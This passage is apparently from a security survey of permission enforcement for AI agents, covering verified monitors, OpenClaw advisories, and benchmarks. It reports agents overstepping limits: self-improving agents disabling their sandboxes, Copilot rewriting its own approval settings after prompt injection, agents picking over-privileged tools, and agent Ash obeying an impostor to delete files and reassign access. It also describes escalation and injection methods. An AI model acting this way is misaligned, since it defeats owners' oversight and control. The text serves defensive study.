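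Cedar can also check whether policies satisfy a given rule for every possible request. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) verifies analyses that translate the policies into logical formulas and use a solver to look for a request that breaks the rule. If the solver is correct, the analysis finds such a request exactly when one exists. Once the framework was in place, verifying five analyses took one work day, and each of three extensions for new Cedar features took four to eight days.

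Such an analysis could tell Ana whether her policies allow any agent to change her settings. It could also catch a misleading edit. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200. The rule looks stricter, but it now allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items.

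These answers assume that the policies and the group data stay the same. If the assistant could remove itself from the group "agents", Ana's "forbid" policy would no longer apply to it, so she has to protect the group data as carefully as the policies.

### Agent monitors that run verified code

Several agent systems from 2026 run their Lean code directly, so they don't need tests to compare it with a second version. In the *Agenra* monitor, for example, Python code passes each proposed tool call to a compiled Lean program, which checks the call and records any permission the call uses up before the tool runs.

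Its main theorem about authority is that each permitted call has a matching permission on both the user's list and the application's list, and that no permission is used beyond its quota. Neither the agent's calls nor their results can change the lists during a task. Lean checks the parts of the proof that cover how the running code uses up quotas and one-time approvals, while other parts are ordinary written proofs. An approval covers one exact call, so the agent needs a new one if it edits the message afterwards or tries again after the tool fails.

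Lean also checks certain changes to the policy. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A. Ana widens the first permission to cover both files. The monitor always uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the only permission that covers B. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, but it can delete A twice.

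*Agenra*'s check certifies a change only if every sequence of calls that worked before still works. In a set of 51 changes, it certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the other 30. Passing the check doesn't show that a change is safe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two passes and lets the agent send a second email, so an owner must check separately what a change newly allows.

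Other projects apply Lean to different parts of an agent:

- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves limits on information flow for the program that calls the language model. Every agent written in its small language inherits them.
- *L3M* (2026) deals with agents that write their own extensions and uses Lean to check those extensions. This matters because some self-improving agents have disabled their own sandboxes. Its developers are adding proofs gradually, and each proof that depends on outside behaviour names that dependency as an assumption.
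- *PerMIT* (2026) protects an agent's long-term memory. It proves that the contents of untrusted memory can't affect what a protected language model sees, even if that language model behaves arbitrarily. The main proofs cover a single user.
- *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) checks whether an agent still has permission at the moment an action takes effect. Its proofs are about a formal model, not the deployed service, and don't show that the service records approvals correctly.

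### Assumptions outside the proofs

The 2010 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, assembler code, startup code and hardware were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the compiled program matches the C code, which reduces the need to trust the compiler. The hardware is still assumed to be correct. *Agenra* relies on Lean's compiler and on the Python code running exactly the call that Lean approved.

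The starting configuration also has to match the policy, because authority confinement only guarantees that a system that already matches its policy will continue to. If Ana's setup program gives the assistant a capability for the settings, and the policy doesn't list that capability, the theorem doesn't apply. Sewell and colleagues left a verified initial setup to future work.

Every action must pass through the monitor, a requirement known as complete mediation. AWS's gateway checks only the tool calls that go through it, so anything the assistant did with a separate command-line tool would go unchecked. In *Agenra*, the surrounding software could log a refusal and then run the tool anyway.

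The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor. *Agenra* uses object identities inside a Python process to keep agents away from the policy, but these don't protect it from arbitrary Python code in the same process. An assistant that could run such code might rewrite its own permissions even though every theorem still held. Running the monitor as a separate component on seL4 would prevent this, because the integrity theorem shows that the assistant could change the monitor's memory only by delivering a message.

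The policy has to express what the owner meant. *Agenra* gives the example of an agent that may send out a report only after a trusted tool has removed the private fields. The policy required the message to come from that tool but didn't specify the tool's input. An attacker's text could therefore pass through the tool and reach the recipient, and the monitor correctly allowed this under the policy.

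Ana's two Cedar policies have a similar flaw. They forbid "change" on the settings but permit "write" in the home folder that contains the settings file, so a write to that file can still change the settings as a side effect. She has to forbid "write" on the file as well.

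## Escalations recorded in deployed agents

Developers of released agents have made mistakes much like Ana's. In 2025, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot could edit a file that held its own approval settings. In March 2026, OpenClaw carried out some subagent requests with administrator rights, no matter who initiated them.

Most of the evidence comes from security advisories, which describe a flaw, the affected versions and usually the fix. Many flaws have a CVE number, which identifies them across databases. An advisory is evidence that an attack was possible, but not that anyone carried it out.

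### Programs and people mistaken for the owner

OpenClaw's gateway, the central program that connects agents, chat services and devices, reserves some operations for the owner. Before version 2026.4.22, when a program on the same machine called one of these operations, the gateway decided whether the caller was the owner by reading a header, a line of information attached to the request. The caller could write that header itself, so a non-owner's program could pose as the owner, according to the advisory for CVE-2026-44118, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*. Cyera, the company that disclosed the flaw, reports in *Claw Chain* that such a program could then control the gateway's configuration, its scheduled jobs and the environment in which commands run.

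The gateway had checked that the program had a valid token to connect, but not whether its requests came from the owner. This broke the invariant that only the owner's requests count as the owner's. The repair resembles Lampson's remedy for impostors, in which the system attaches the sender's identity. The server now issues one token to owners and another to everyone else, and uses only the token to decide whether a request comes from the owner. This protects Ana as long as her assistant can't read her token, which it could do, for instance, through a command-line tool that runs under her account.

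The public record of this flaw is confusing. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, the gateway relied on "spoofable server-issued bearer tokens", but those tokens are the repair for the original flaw, which was that callers could forge the header.

People could also get past OpenClaw's list of permitted chat senders by changing their names. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes 13 advisories about this flaw. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, for example, an account has a permanent identifier and a display name. OpenClaw accepted a match with either, so anyone could pass the check by adopting a listed name. The developers fixed this by removing the comparison with display names. On Telegram, they stopped matching usernames, which one person can give up and another can claim.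 They also wrote a tool that replaces usernames in existing lists with permanent numbers.

OpenClaw's tests couldn't catch the Telegram flaw because one of them required OpenClaw to accept a message from a listed username. Since the repair, that test passes only if OpenClaw blocks the message.

### Impersonation and obedience in a two-week test

In *Agents of Chaos*, the language model often had to infer who the owner was. Shapira and colleagues counted at least ten significant security breaches over two weeks, one of which came close to a takeover.

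The agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the matter to Chris. The other researcher then changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes, was not Chris's, and refused.

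The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and accepted the name as genuine. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

Shapira and colleagues call this a full compromise of the agent's identity and governance. The impostor reassigned access by adding instructions to the agent's context. Such instructions change whom the agent obeys, but they give an impostor control of the machine only if the agent has administrator rights on it, as some agents in the study did.

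Nothing outside the language model checked who was giving the orders. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's system instructions so it is available in every channel. That would help, but the language model would still have to compare it with the sender's ID. It would be safer for software outside the model to verify the ID and refuse owner-only operations to everyone else.

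Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the early refusals were poor evidence of safety. After the two weeks, another researcher used the same method to make the agent Ash email a false accusation to all its contacts.

Non-owners also got agents to act for them without impersonating anyone. One researcher asked Doug and Mira, two agents the researcher did not own, to run commands, list directories and transfer files, and they complied with most of the requests. The agent Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine emails unrelated to that person. These cases broke the invariant that a non-owner can get no more from an agent than its owner has allowed. Software could not enforce this invariant because the owners had set no restrictions on tool use. This is a confused deputy problem, and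 it can do as much harm as the agent's permissions allow.

Agents also resisted some attempts. One researcher emailed Doug and Mira in the name of their owner, Andy, and claimed that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to follow the email, but they then sought confirmation from the same Discord account that had supposedly been taken over. An impostor controlling that account would have given the same answer as Andy, so the check couldn't have detected a real takeover. Ash ran on the language model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira on Claude Opus 4.6, so the difference in outcomes could come from the model, the kind of attack or both.

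In another failed attempt, a non-owner tried to persuade an agent called Jarvis to correct a bank account number in a stored email. Jarvis shared storage with the mail server, and the non-owner pointed out that Jarvis could edit the data there directly. Jarvis declined and kept to the normal mail interface. Its permissions did not prevent the edit, so only the language model's choice protected the owner's mail.

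### Approvals broader than the approver's own rights

OpenClaw groups permissions into scopes. Someone with the pairing scope may approve connections from new devices. The administrator scope allows much more, including changing the rules about which commands a connected machine will run.

According to OSV's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq* (2026), someone with only the pairing scope could approve a device that asked for administrator access. The gateway checked whether the caller was allowed to approve devices. It didn't check whether the caller held the rights that the device would receive. This is partly the direct route to owner-level control, because the software let someone else make an administrator's decision. It is also a failure of attenuation. The missing invariant was:

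scopes(device) ⊆ scopes(approver)

Version 2026.3.22 enforced this by rejecting any request for scopes that the approver lacked. But people could also approve devices with a chat command, which called the same approval code without passing on the caller's scopes, so the check couldn't limit what the device received. This second flaw is CVE-2026-33579. *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026), a copy of the advisory in GCVE's public database, describes the escalation as "reopened" in its title. From version 2026.3.28, the chat command passes the caller's scopes to the check.

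OpenClaw also lacked a similar check for nodes, the machines on which it runs commands. OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) describes how an operator with few rights could approve a node with broader rights. An inductive proof like the one for the file system would have had to cover each of these operations separately. After the first repair, it would have succeeded for device approval through the gateway but failed for the chat command.

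Devices could also gain rights after their approval. Averlon's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* concerns an operation that renews a device's token. If the device had been approved for administrator access, someone with only the pairing scope could use this operation to get an administrator's token. Comparing the new token with the device's approval wouldn't have caught this, because the device, unlike the caller, was entitled to those rights. The new token has to be limited to rights that the device is approved for and the caller already holds.

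Averlon's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8* describes a gateway that could silently widen certain devices' access from reading to full administration when they reconnected, without anyone's approval. Version 2026.3.25 requires explicit approval for any such change.

These repairs didn't end the problems with pairing. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026), published in July, people allowed to send an agent chat commands could issue codes to start pairing a new device, even if they had no owner, administrator or pairing rights.

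### Subagents with made-up administrator rights

Ana's scheduler runs every job with her rights, whoever queued it. OpenClaw had a very similar problem in the software that let plugins (add-ons from various developers) use subagents. Each request to the gateway is supposed to come from a client with certain scopes. For requests from these subagents, the software made up a client that always had broad administrator scopes.

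This was more dangerous because OpenClaw let some plugins' web addresses bypass the gateway's normal login. The bypass was reasonable, since those plugins receive messages from outside services and need to verify the senders in their own way. According to GCVE's *GHSA-XW77-45GV-P728* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-32916, an outsider with no login could trigger actions reserved for administrators, such as reading session data, deleting sessions and starting agents.

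The flaw broke the invariant that a subagent's request carries no more authority than whoever caused it. The gateway couldn't check this because the software had discarded the original caller's identity and scopes, which version 2026.3.11 keeps. The flaw first appeared in version 2026.3.7, so an owner who had checked the version before that would not have found it.

One function still generated administrator rights after this repair. GCVE's *GHSA-H4JX-HJR3-FHGC* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-35645, reports that when a request to delete sessions had no client attached, the software fell back to the administrator scope. The fix for this flaw limits the deletion to the caller's scope.

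Deleting sessions doesn't give anyone owner-level control, and the advisory rates the flaw as moderate. But the fallback is a useful example for scheduler designers, because a job may run hours after the request that created it, when no client is connected, and the software still has to determine whose rights apply. Ana's repaired scheduler uses the rights of whoever queued the job, so it must save that information with the job. If the information is missing, the job should have no rights.

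OpenClaw also used to store messages between agents in the same form as messages from the user, so an attacker who influenced one agent could give a second agent instructions that seemed to come from its user. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the software now saves a label with each such message to show that it came from another session, and adds a short note to the text that the language model reads. The label could support a permission check like the one in Conflux, where an action needs the permission of everyone who influenced it. The language model may still follow the message despite the note.

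### Agents with access to approval settings

CVE-2025-53773 is a clear case of the side-effect route. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, GitHub Copilot could modify project files without the user's approval, including a settings file for the programmer's editor. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, recounts how the security researcher Johann Rehberger used prompt injection to make Copilot change the settings so that its later actions no longer needed approval.

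An agent with permission to edit the project could therefore remove the approval requirement, just as Ana's assistant could change its permissions by writing in her home folder. The invariant should have been that only the user can decide which actions need approval. The system lacked an approval check for writes to that one file. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists Microsoft Visual Studio 2022 versions from 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12 as affected. It classifies the flaw as command injection, so someone searching the database for permission errors could easily miss it.

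Willison wrote in September 2025 that sensible agents had since locked down their ability to change their own settings. But Rehberger had by then found a way around this on computers with more than one coding agent. An attacker could trick one agent into changing another's configuration. Suppose Ana's assistant and a separate coding agent both run under her account, and each protects only its own settings:

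| | Assistant's settings | Coding agent's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | protected | can write |
| Coding agent | can write | protected |

Each agent passes a check that it can't change its own settings, but the assistant can loosen the coding agent's settings, and the coding agent can then loosen the assistant's. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) independently reported the same weakness and said in March 2026 that it still worked, even though agents had become better at protecting themselves.

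A single developer can't easily fix this without knowing which other agents an owner has installed. Ana could run each agent under its own account, without access to the other's files, or keep both settings files where neither agent can write. Her invariant then has to be that no agent can change any agent's permissions.

OpenClaw's rules for running commands had a related flaw. A connected machine keeps a list of approved commands, and a general gateway function for sending instructions to the machine could also rewrite that list. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the flaw as an assumption that any operator who could run commands should also be able to change the rules for running them. The developers removed the rule-changing operations from that function. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that changing the rules remotely should require a separate procedure with a higher level of trust.

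The sandbox meant to confine an agent's commands relied on a similar assumption, that only the owner could write its configuration. OpenClaw passed that configuration to the container software Docker without checking it. A malicious plugin, or an agent that could write to the configuration, could have requested access to Docker's own controls and then escaped the sandbox. The fix added 691 lines and removed six. Of the new lines, 208 are a validation step that rejects sensitive folders and unsafe settings before a container starts.

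### The 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues collected all 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and sorted them by the component with the flaw and by the attacker's technique. For representative cases, they also compared the code before and after the fix to find the assumption that had failed.

| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
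| Connections to chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for running commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the language model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host computer, language-model provider and messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, seven rated critical and 47 rated high. The theorems about agents in DelegateGuard, APC and Conflux all assume that the software that checks permissions works correctly, but in OpenClaw the gateway does much of this checking, and it had more advisories than any other component.

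Prompt injection plays a part in more than the 11 advisories that concern the text the language model reads. Many of the other flaws become dangerous when injected text makes an agent call the faulty component, but their advisories are counted under that component.

The main finding is that OpenClaw enforced trust separately at each place in the code that calls a sensitive function. The repeated flaws in device approval fit this description well. The approval code contained the rule about scopes, but every command that used this code had to supply the caller's scopes. A developer who added a command and forgot to supply them would create a new flaw without changing the rule.

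The 13 flaws in checking sender names all arose because each connection to a chat service had its own code for recognizing permitted senders, and its developer decided separately which field to trust. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13. They recommend that the software check every request at a common boundary, together with a record of who started it.

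A programming language can help enforce this. The Nextcloud Talk fix removed "matched by name" from the results the function could return, so any code that still relied on such a match would cause a type error. OpenClaw could protect device approval similarly by requiring the caller's scopes in every call, so that the compiler would reject a command that omitted them.

But a common boundary isn't enough if it misinterprets the requests it checks. Most of the 77 flaws in the rules for running commands come from the assumption that a command's text reveals what it will do. The command shell sometimes interpreted the same text differently from OpenClaw. Some programs also contain many smaller programs, so approving one for a harmless purpose could allow the others to run. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running approved programs directly, without a shell, which removes the difference in interpretation.

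Their finding about call sites is based on the repairs they examined closely, not on a count across all 470 advisories. Much of the detailed analysis also uses an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories. For example, the 13 flaws in sender names come from the 35 chat advisories in that snapshot, while the full collection has 119 chat advisories. The pattern is convincing because similar errors recurred in code that different people wrote for different services, but the share of all flaws that fit it is unknown.

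One attack in the study didn't need a flaw in the permission code. Someone published a skill, a package of instructions for the agent, and advertised it as a source of financial data. It included instructions for users to install an extra program, which was malicious. If Ana followed them, she would run the program herself with her own rights, so no rule about her assistant would apply. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing and signing skills before agents can load them.

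### Flaws outside the checked claims

OpenClaw's developers had used model checking on several of the components in these advisories. But the claims that OpenClaw lists could all be true while the flaws existed:

| Checked claim | Flaw | Why the claim could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| A token or password blocks attackers who lack it | A program could claim to be the owner | The program had a valid token |
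| Pairing requests expire, and only a limited number can wait | An approver could grant administrator access without having it | The request could be new and the only one waiting |
| A command must be on the allowed list and have any required approval | An operator could rewrite the approval rules | The command satisfied the rewritten rules |
| An unauthorized control command can't get around the rule about mentions | Non-owners could issue pairing codes by chat | The senders were authorized to give commands |
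| Direct messages from different people stay in separate sessions | The software stored one agent's message like a user's | The sessions themselves stayed separate |

The list also has no claim covering the scopes of subagents (CVE-2026-32916 and CVE-2026-35645) or the flaws in token renewal and reconnection. Most of its claims about access concern who can get in, how many requests can wait and which conversations stay separate, whereas the flaws concern what someone already inside can claim to be, approve or change.

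This doesn't show that the model checking was wrong. A check of the missing invariant could have found the problem with device approval, provided that its formal model included both ways to approve a device. In simplified notation, the system after the first repair was:

```
GATEWAY:  if p may pair and requested ⊆ scopes(p)
          then the device receives requested

CHAT:     if p may pair
          then the device receives requested
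```

The invariant is that no device receives a scope its approver lacks. A formal model with only GATEWAY satisfies this invariant. When the model also includes CHAT, the checker finds a one-step counterexample in which a person who has the pairing scope but not administrator access approves a device for administrator access.

The person who writes the formal model could overlook the chat command as easily as the programmer overlooked its missing check. It would be better to search the program for every place that calls the approval code and include a transition in the model for each. The developers would have to repeat the search whenever the code changed.

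Flaws in how commands are interpreted are harder to judge. A formal model that records only whether a command is on the list can't represent a case where OpenClaw and the shell interpret the command differently. OpenClaw's formal models are unpublished, so outsiders can't check how they handle this.

### Advisories are not a count of escalations

The number of advisories depends heavily on how many people are looking for flaws. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 of the 470, and another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February. OpenClaw had gained more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of its relaunch, which made it an attractive subject for security researchers. An agent with ten advisories could be safer than OpenClaw, or it could have had less scrutiny. The records are even less useful for judging agents that companies build for their own use, because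 their flaws may never become public.

The number also depends on what the project counts as a flaw. OpenClaw trusts anyone who can modify its configuration files, so an agent that takes control by editing them crosses no boundary that OpenClaw promises to defend. Such a case might never lead to an advisory, even though Ana would consider it exactly the escalation she wanted to prevent.

The advisories also don't show how often attackers used these flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the exploitation status of the Copilot flaw as "none", but an owner whose settings changed silently might never have noticed or reported it. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* cites an estimate that between 65,000 and 180,000 OpenClaw servers were accessible from the public internet. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ran a vulnerable version. Reaching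 a server also wasn't enough to impersonate its owner, because the program making the false claim had to be on the same machine with a valid token.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and kept 162 that described concrete security concerns. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's official repository. Access-control failures were among the most prominent weaknesses in both sources. The share of Reddit posts kept doesn't measure how often escalations happen, because people post about worries as well as incidents and may not notice an attack. Akhond and colleagues also treat the posts and issues as reports of concerns, and didn't confirm that an attacker could exploit each one.

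*Agents of Chaos* can't supply a failure rate either, because Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities without trying to estimate how often agents fail, and they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. The impostor's success in a private channel shows that Ash didn't reliably recognize its owner. To estimate how often such an attack works, someone would have to fix the attack in advance, repeat it under the same conditions and count the failed attempts too.

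## Experiments that measure enforcement

An attack on a monitored agent succeeds only if the language model proposes the harmful action and the monitor lets it through:

success rate = (share of attacks in which the language model proposes the action) × (share of those proposals that the monitor permits)

A low attack success rate can come from a cautious language model, a strict monitor or both. A more persuasive attack can overcome the model's caution, so an owner needs the monitor to block every harmful proposal. Experiments that report only the overall success rate can't show whether the monitor does this.

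### Proposals from two small language models

Tran-Truong and colleagues measured the two shares separately for DelegateGuard. They built 45 attacked cases from five office workflows, such as summarizing a contract or reviewing code. In each case, the attacker used text in a tool result, shared memory or another agent's message to tell the agent to send data to an outside address, create a subagent with extra permissions or keep acting after someone had revoked its grant.

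Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. Both are small open language models from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about newer models. *Bounded Agents* cites a much larger test, the Gray Swan IPI Arena, in which all 13 leading language models complied with some of the 272,000 attacks. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. At the lowest rate, an attacker would expect about five successes in a thousand attempts.

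DelegateGuard blocked all 86 harmful proposals. Each one either exceeded the agent's grant or relied on a revoked grant, so any monitor that applied the rules correctly would have blocked them all. The result therefore shows that the software follows its specification. A run over 517,401 emails from the company Enron shows the same thing. The monitor allowed every reply to the user and blocked every attempt to send a message to an outside address.

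### Why a fifth of the workflows still leaked

In a longer test, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages. If the monitor refused an action, the agent learned why and could try once more. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine of 45 with it. The agents completed the task in all 45 harmless runs.

Each workflow had nine attacked runs, and all nine leaks happened in code review, so every attacked code review leaked. The agent's task was to post a comment where outsiders could read it, and DelegateGuard, which ignores content, couldn't stop it from including details of a secret vulnerability. The leak rate of 0.20 reflects the test's design, in which one workflow in five had a public destination. The rate could be much higher for an agent that only posts in public, while an agent with only private destinations might not leak this way at all.

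Tran-Truong and colleagues also wrote 26 attacks to probe the monitor's limits and tried them against simpler defences:

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Harmless tasks blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Labels that limit where data may go | 3 | 0 |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

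On this measure, DelegateGuard was no better than a list of permitted destinations. It did better in ten other cases, blocking all ten actions while the list allowed them. In five, the agent tried to keep working after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. The cancelled tasks matter more to Ana because they test whether she can still stop her assistant.

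The monitor's results also depended heavily on what the grant allowed. When the researchers added one outside address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the original 45 attacks succeeded, and only those that used a revoked grant still failed. When the grant left out permission to send, the monitor blocked all 45 harmless tasks.

### Attack actions inserted by the test software

*Bounded Agents* tests the Agentic Principal Chain (APC) without relying on an attacker to persuade a language model. Many of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 starts the user's task, and after its first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the benchmark's attack call as if the model had proposed it. The first share in the formula is then 100%, so the result mostly measures the monitor.

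The test covered 609 combinations of a task and an attack:

| Kind of harm | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to an attacker | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Changing an account password | 87.5% | 0% |
| Deleting data or removing users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Making unwanted changes, such as new calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without APC because they needed something that wasn't there yet, such as data the agent hadn't read.

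Eighteen attacks succeeded despite APC. In 14 of them, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. For example, an agent allowed to create a calendar event for Ana is also allowed to create one for an attacker. The other four attacks deleted files, which the policy didn't prohibit after a read.

APC was also tested on two benchmarks in which software checked each attack call without running a live agent. In InjecAgent, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attempts to cause direct harm succeeded. The successful attacks needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. In Agent Security Bench, APC blocked all 200 disruptive attacks but let through 60 of 200 stealthy ones. Those 60 used two data-export tools that the test had classified as "write" because of the benchmark's categories. That mistake let data out, as the theorem about prohibited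 pairs would predict.

The full count of 3,154 test instances is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Besides the tests above, it includes 99 delegation chains, 949 AgentDojo runs that measure useful work, and 43 variants of attacks that APC's designer wrote. The 949 runs overlap with the 609 combinations. APC blocked 23 of the 24 variants that aimed at a prohibited outcome. The one it missed read data in one session and sent it in the next.

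*Bounded Agents* overstates its test when it describes the inserted call as a simulation of a fully compromised language model. Such a model could try several calls, learn from refusals and mix harmful steps with legitimate ones over many turns, and the paper acknowledges that its method doesn't cover an attacker like this. A result of 0% therefore applies only to the calls the software inserted.

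### SEAgent and AGENTCAP with live language models

Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or InjecAgent. Without protection, 39.14% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. SEAgent did better than APC on InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, partly because its rules stop an agent from making sensitive changes after it reads unfiltered outside text. Another reason is that a live language model chose the actions in SEAgent's test and never attempted some of the attacks that APC had to block.

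SEAgent's protection against confused deputies has much less support. Ji and colleagues demonstrate it with one case, in which a browsing agent with hidden malicious instructions asks another agent to unlock a door and SEAgent blocks the request. This shows that the protection can work, but it doesn't measure how often it does.

Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP with two language models, running each condition once:

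| Benchmark | Language model | Attack success without / with AGENTCAP | User tasks completed under attack without / with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% / 5.09% | 73.61% / 74.88% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% / 0% | 75.68% / 75.04% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% / 8.63% | 74.10% / 69.92% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% / 0% | 72.96% / 69.92% |

AGENTCAP's policies had gaps, even though no attack succeeded with GPT-5.4. The attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o exposed several. Some used an argument that the policy didn't check, and others brought in the attacker's value through a field without a label. Other attacks only needed the agent to write a certain reply, which a monitor of tool calls can't prevent. Suresh and Gao finalized the policies before the tests, so the same gaps were there when GPT-5.4 ran, and another language model might exploit them.

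Progent dates from 2025, and both projects tested it again in 2026. Suresh and Gao ran AGENTCAP and Progent with GPT-4o on the same 949 attacked cases and found that they stopped about the same number of attacks. But agents completed only 59.64% of user tasks under Progent, compared with 74.88% under AGENTCAP. GPT-4o wrote Progent's policies during each task, and they often blocked legitimate calls with values it hadn't allowed for. *Bounded Agents* used handwritten policies instead. Progent then blocked every attack in the settings available for comparison, and agents completed slightly more work than with APC. Progent is therefore still competitive when someone writes its policies carefully. *Bounded Agents* used a version from before the solver checked policy updates, so it didn't test whether that check stops an agent from expanding its permissions.

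CaMeL's 2025 results are harder to rely on because the newer evidence, the front-door attack by Ji and colleagues, is a single failure and doesn't show how often such failures occur.

Conflux has no comparable result. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say that their AgentDojo runs only read data. An agent that never tries to change anything will record no harmful actions with or without a monitor, so these runs don't test whether Conflux blocks them.

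### The cost in useful work

Blocking every action would stop every attack, so the share of attacks stopped means little without a measure of completed work. The APC evaluation ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 949 AgentDojo cases under two settings. The strict setting refused any action that needed human approval, and the interactive setting simulated that approval when it was the only requirement left.

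| Setting | Cases | No monitor | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 560 | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 144 | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 140 | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Chat | 105 | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all cases, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict setting and 8.6 under the interactive one. The drop varied a lot between task types, and the rate for travel tasks did not fall at all when approvals were available.

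AGENTCAP reduced task completion only slightly under attack, as the earlier table shows. On AgentDojo tasks without an attack, completion fell by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell by 3.9 and 2.0 points, respectively.

Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's protection and its usefulness on different benchmarks, so their results don't show how much work it would prevent in the settings where it stopped every attack. In a test of everyday tool use, it wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which used Wikipedia as a source. But turning on SEAgent's memory lowered correctness on tasks that needed two tools from 74.39% to 50.00%. They call the average loss across all tasks modest, which hides this drop. They ran their multi-agent test without the security labels and rules, so SEAgent's good completion rates there don't reflect any work lost to blocking.

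Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested Conflux on 351 artificial delegation cases, without a language model, to estimate the effect of imprecise records. When the records listed everyone who might have written a piece of data, Conflux's rule refused 35 of the 208 tasks that an agent could have completed safely. It refused none of them when the records listed only the actual contributors. With either kind of record, the rule stopped all 48 attacks that worked when the monitor checked only the person making the request.

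### Choosing more power than a task needs

An agent can overreach even when no one is attacking it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any one of the six tools could complete the task. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by editing the company database directly. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions.

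Six of the eleven language models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks while they still had an untried ordinary one. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but failures still affected their choices. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, but picked one in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 more after trying two.

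These percentages understate how often agents overreached. Once all three ordinary tools had failed, the benchmark stopped counting the use of a powerful tool as overreach, even though retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in October with eight language models. They added a note to each tool's description giving its level of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. This reduced overreach by up to 19.3 percentage points, half the original rate. Notes about response time had no such effect, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause.

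With most of the language models, however, the notes mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least power necessary worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half of the tasks were still not completed that way, and Parkinson and colleagues recommend the notes only as a supplement to enforcement.

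In these tests the agent had permission to use every tool, so a monitor that enforced its permissions would have allowed every choice. Suppose Ana gives her assistant both the quiet-hours wrapper and a general tool for editing the settings file. If the wrapper fails briefly, the assistant may use the general tool, which would let it change its own permissions. Ana can prevent this by withholding the general tool.

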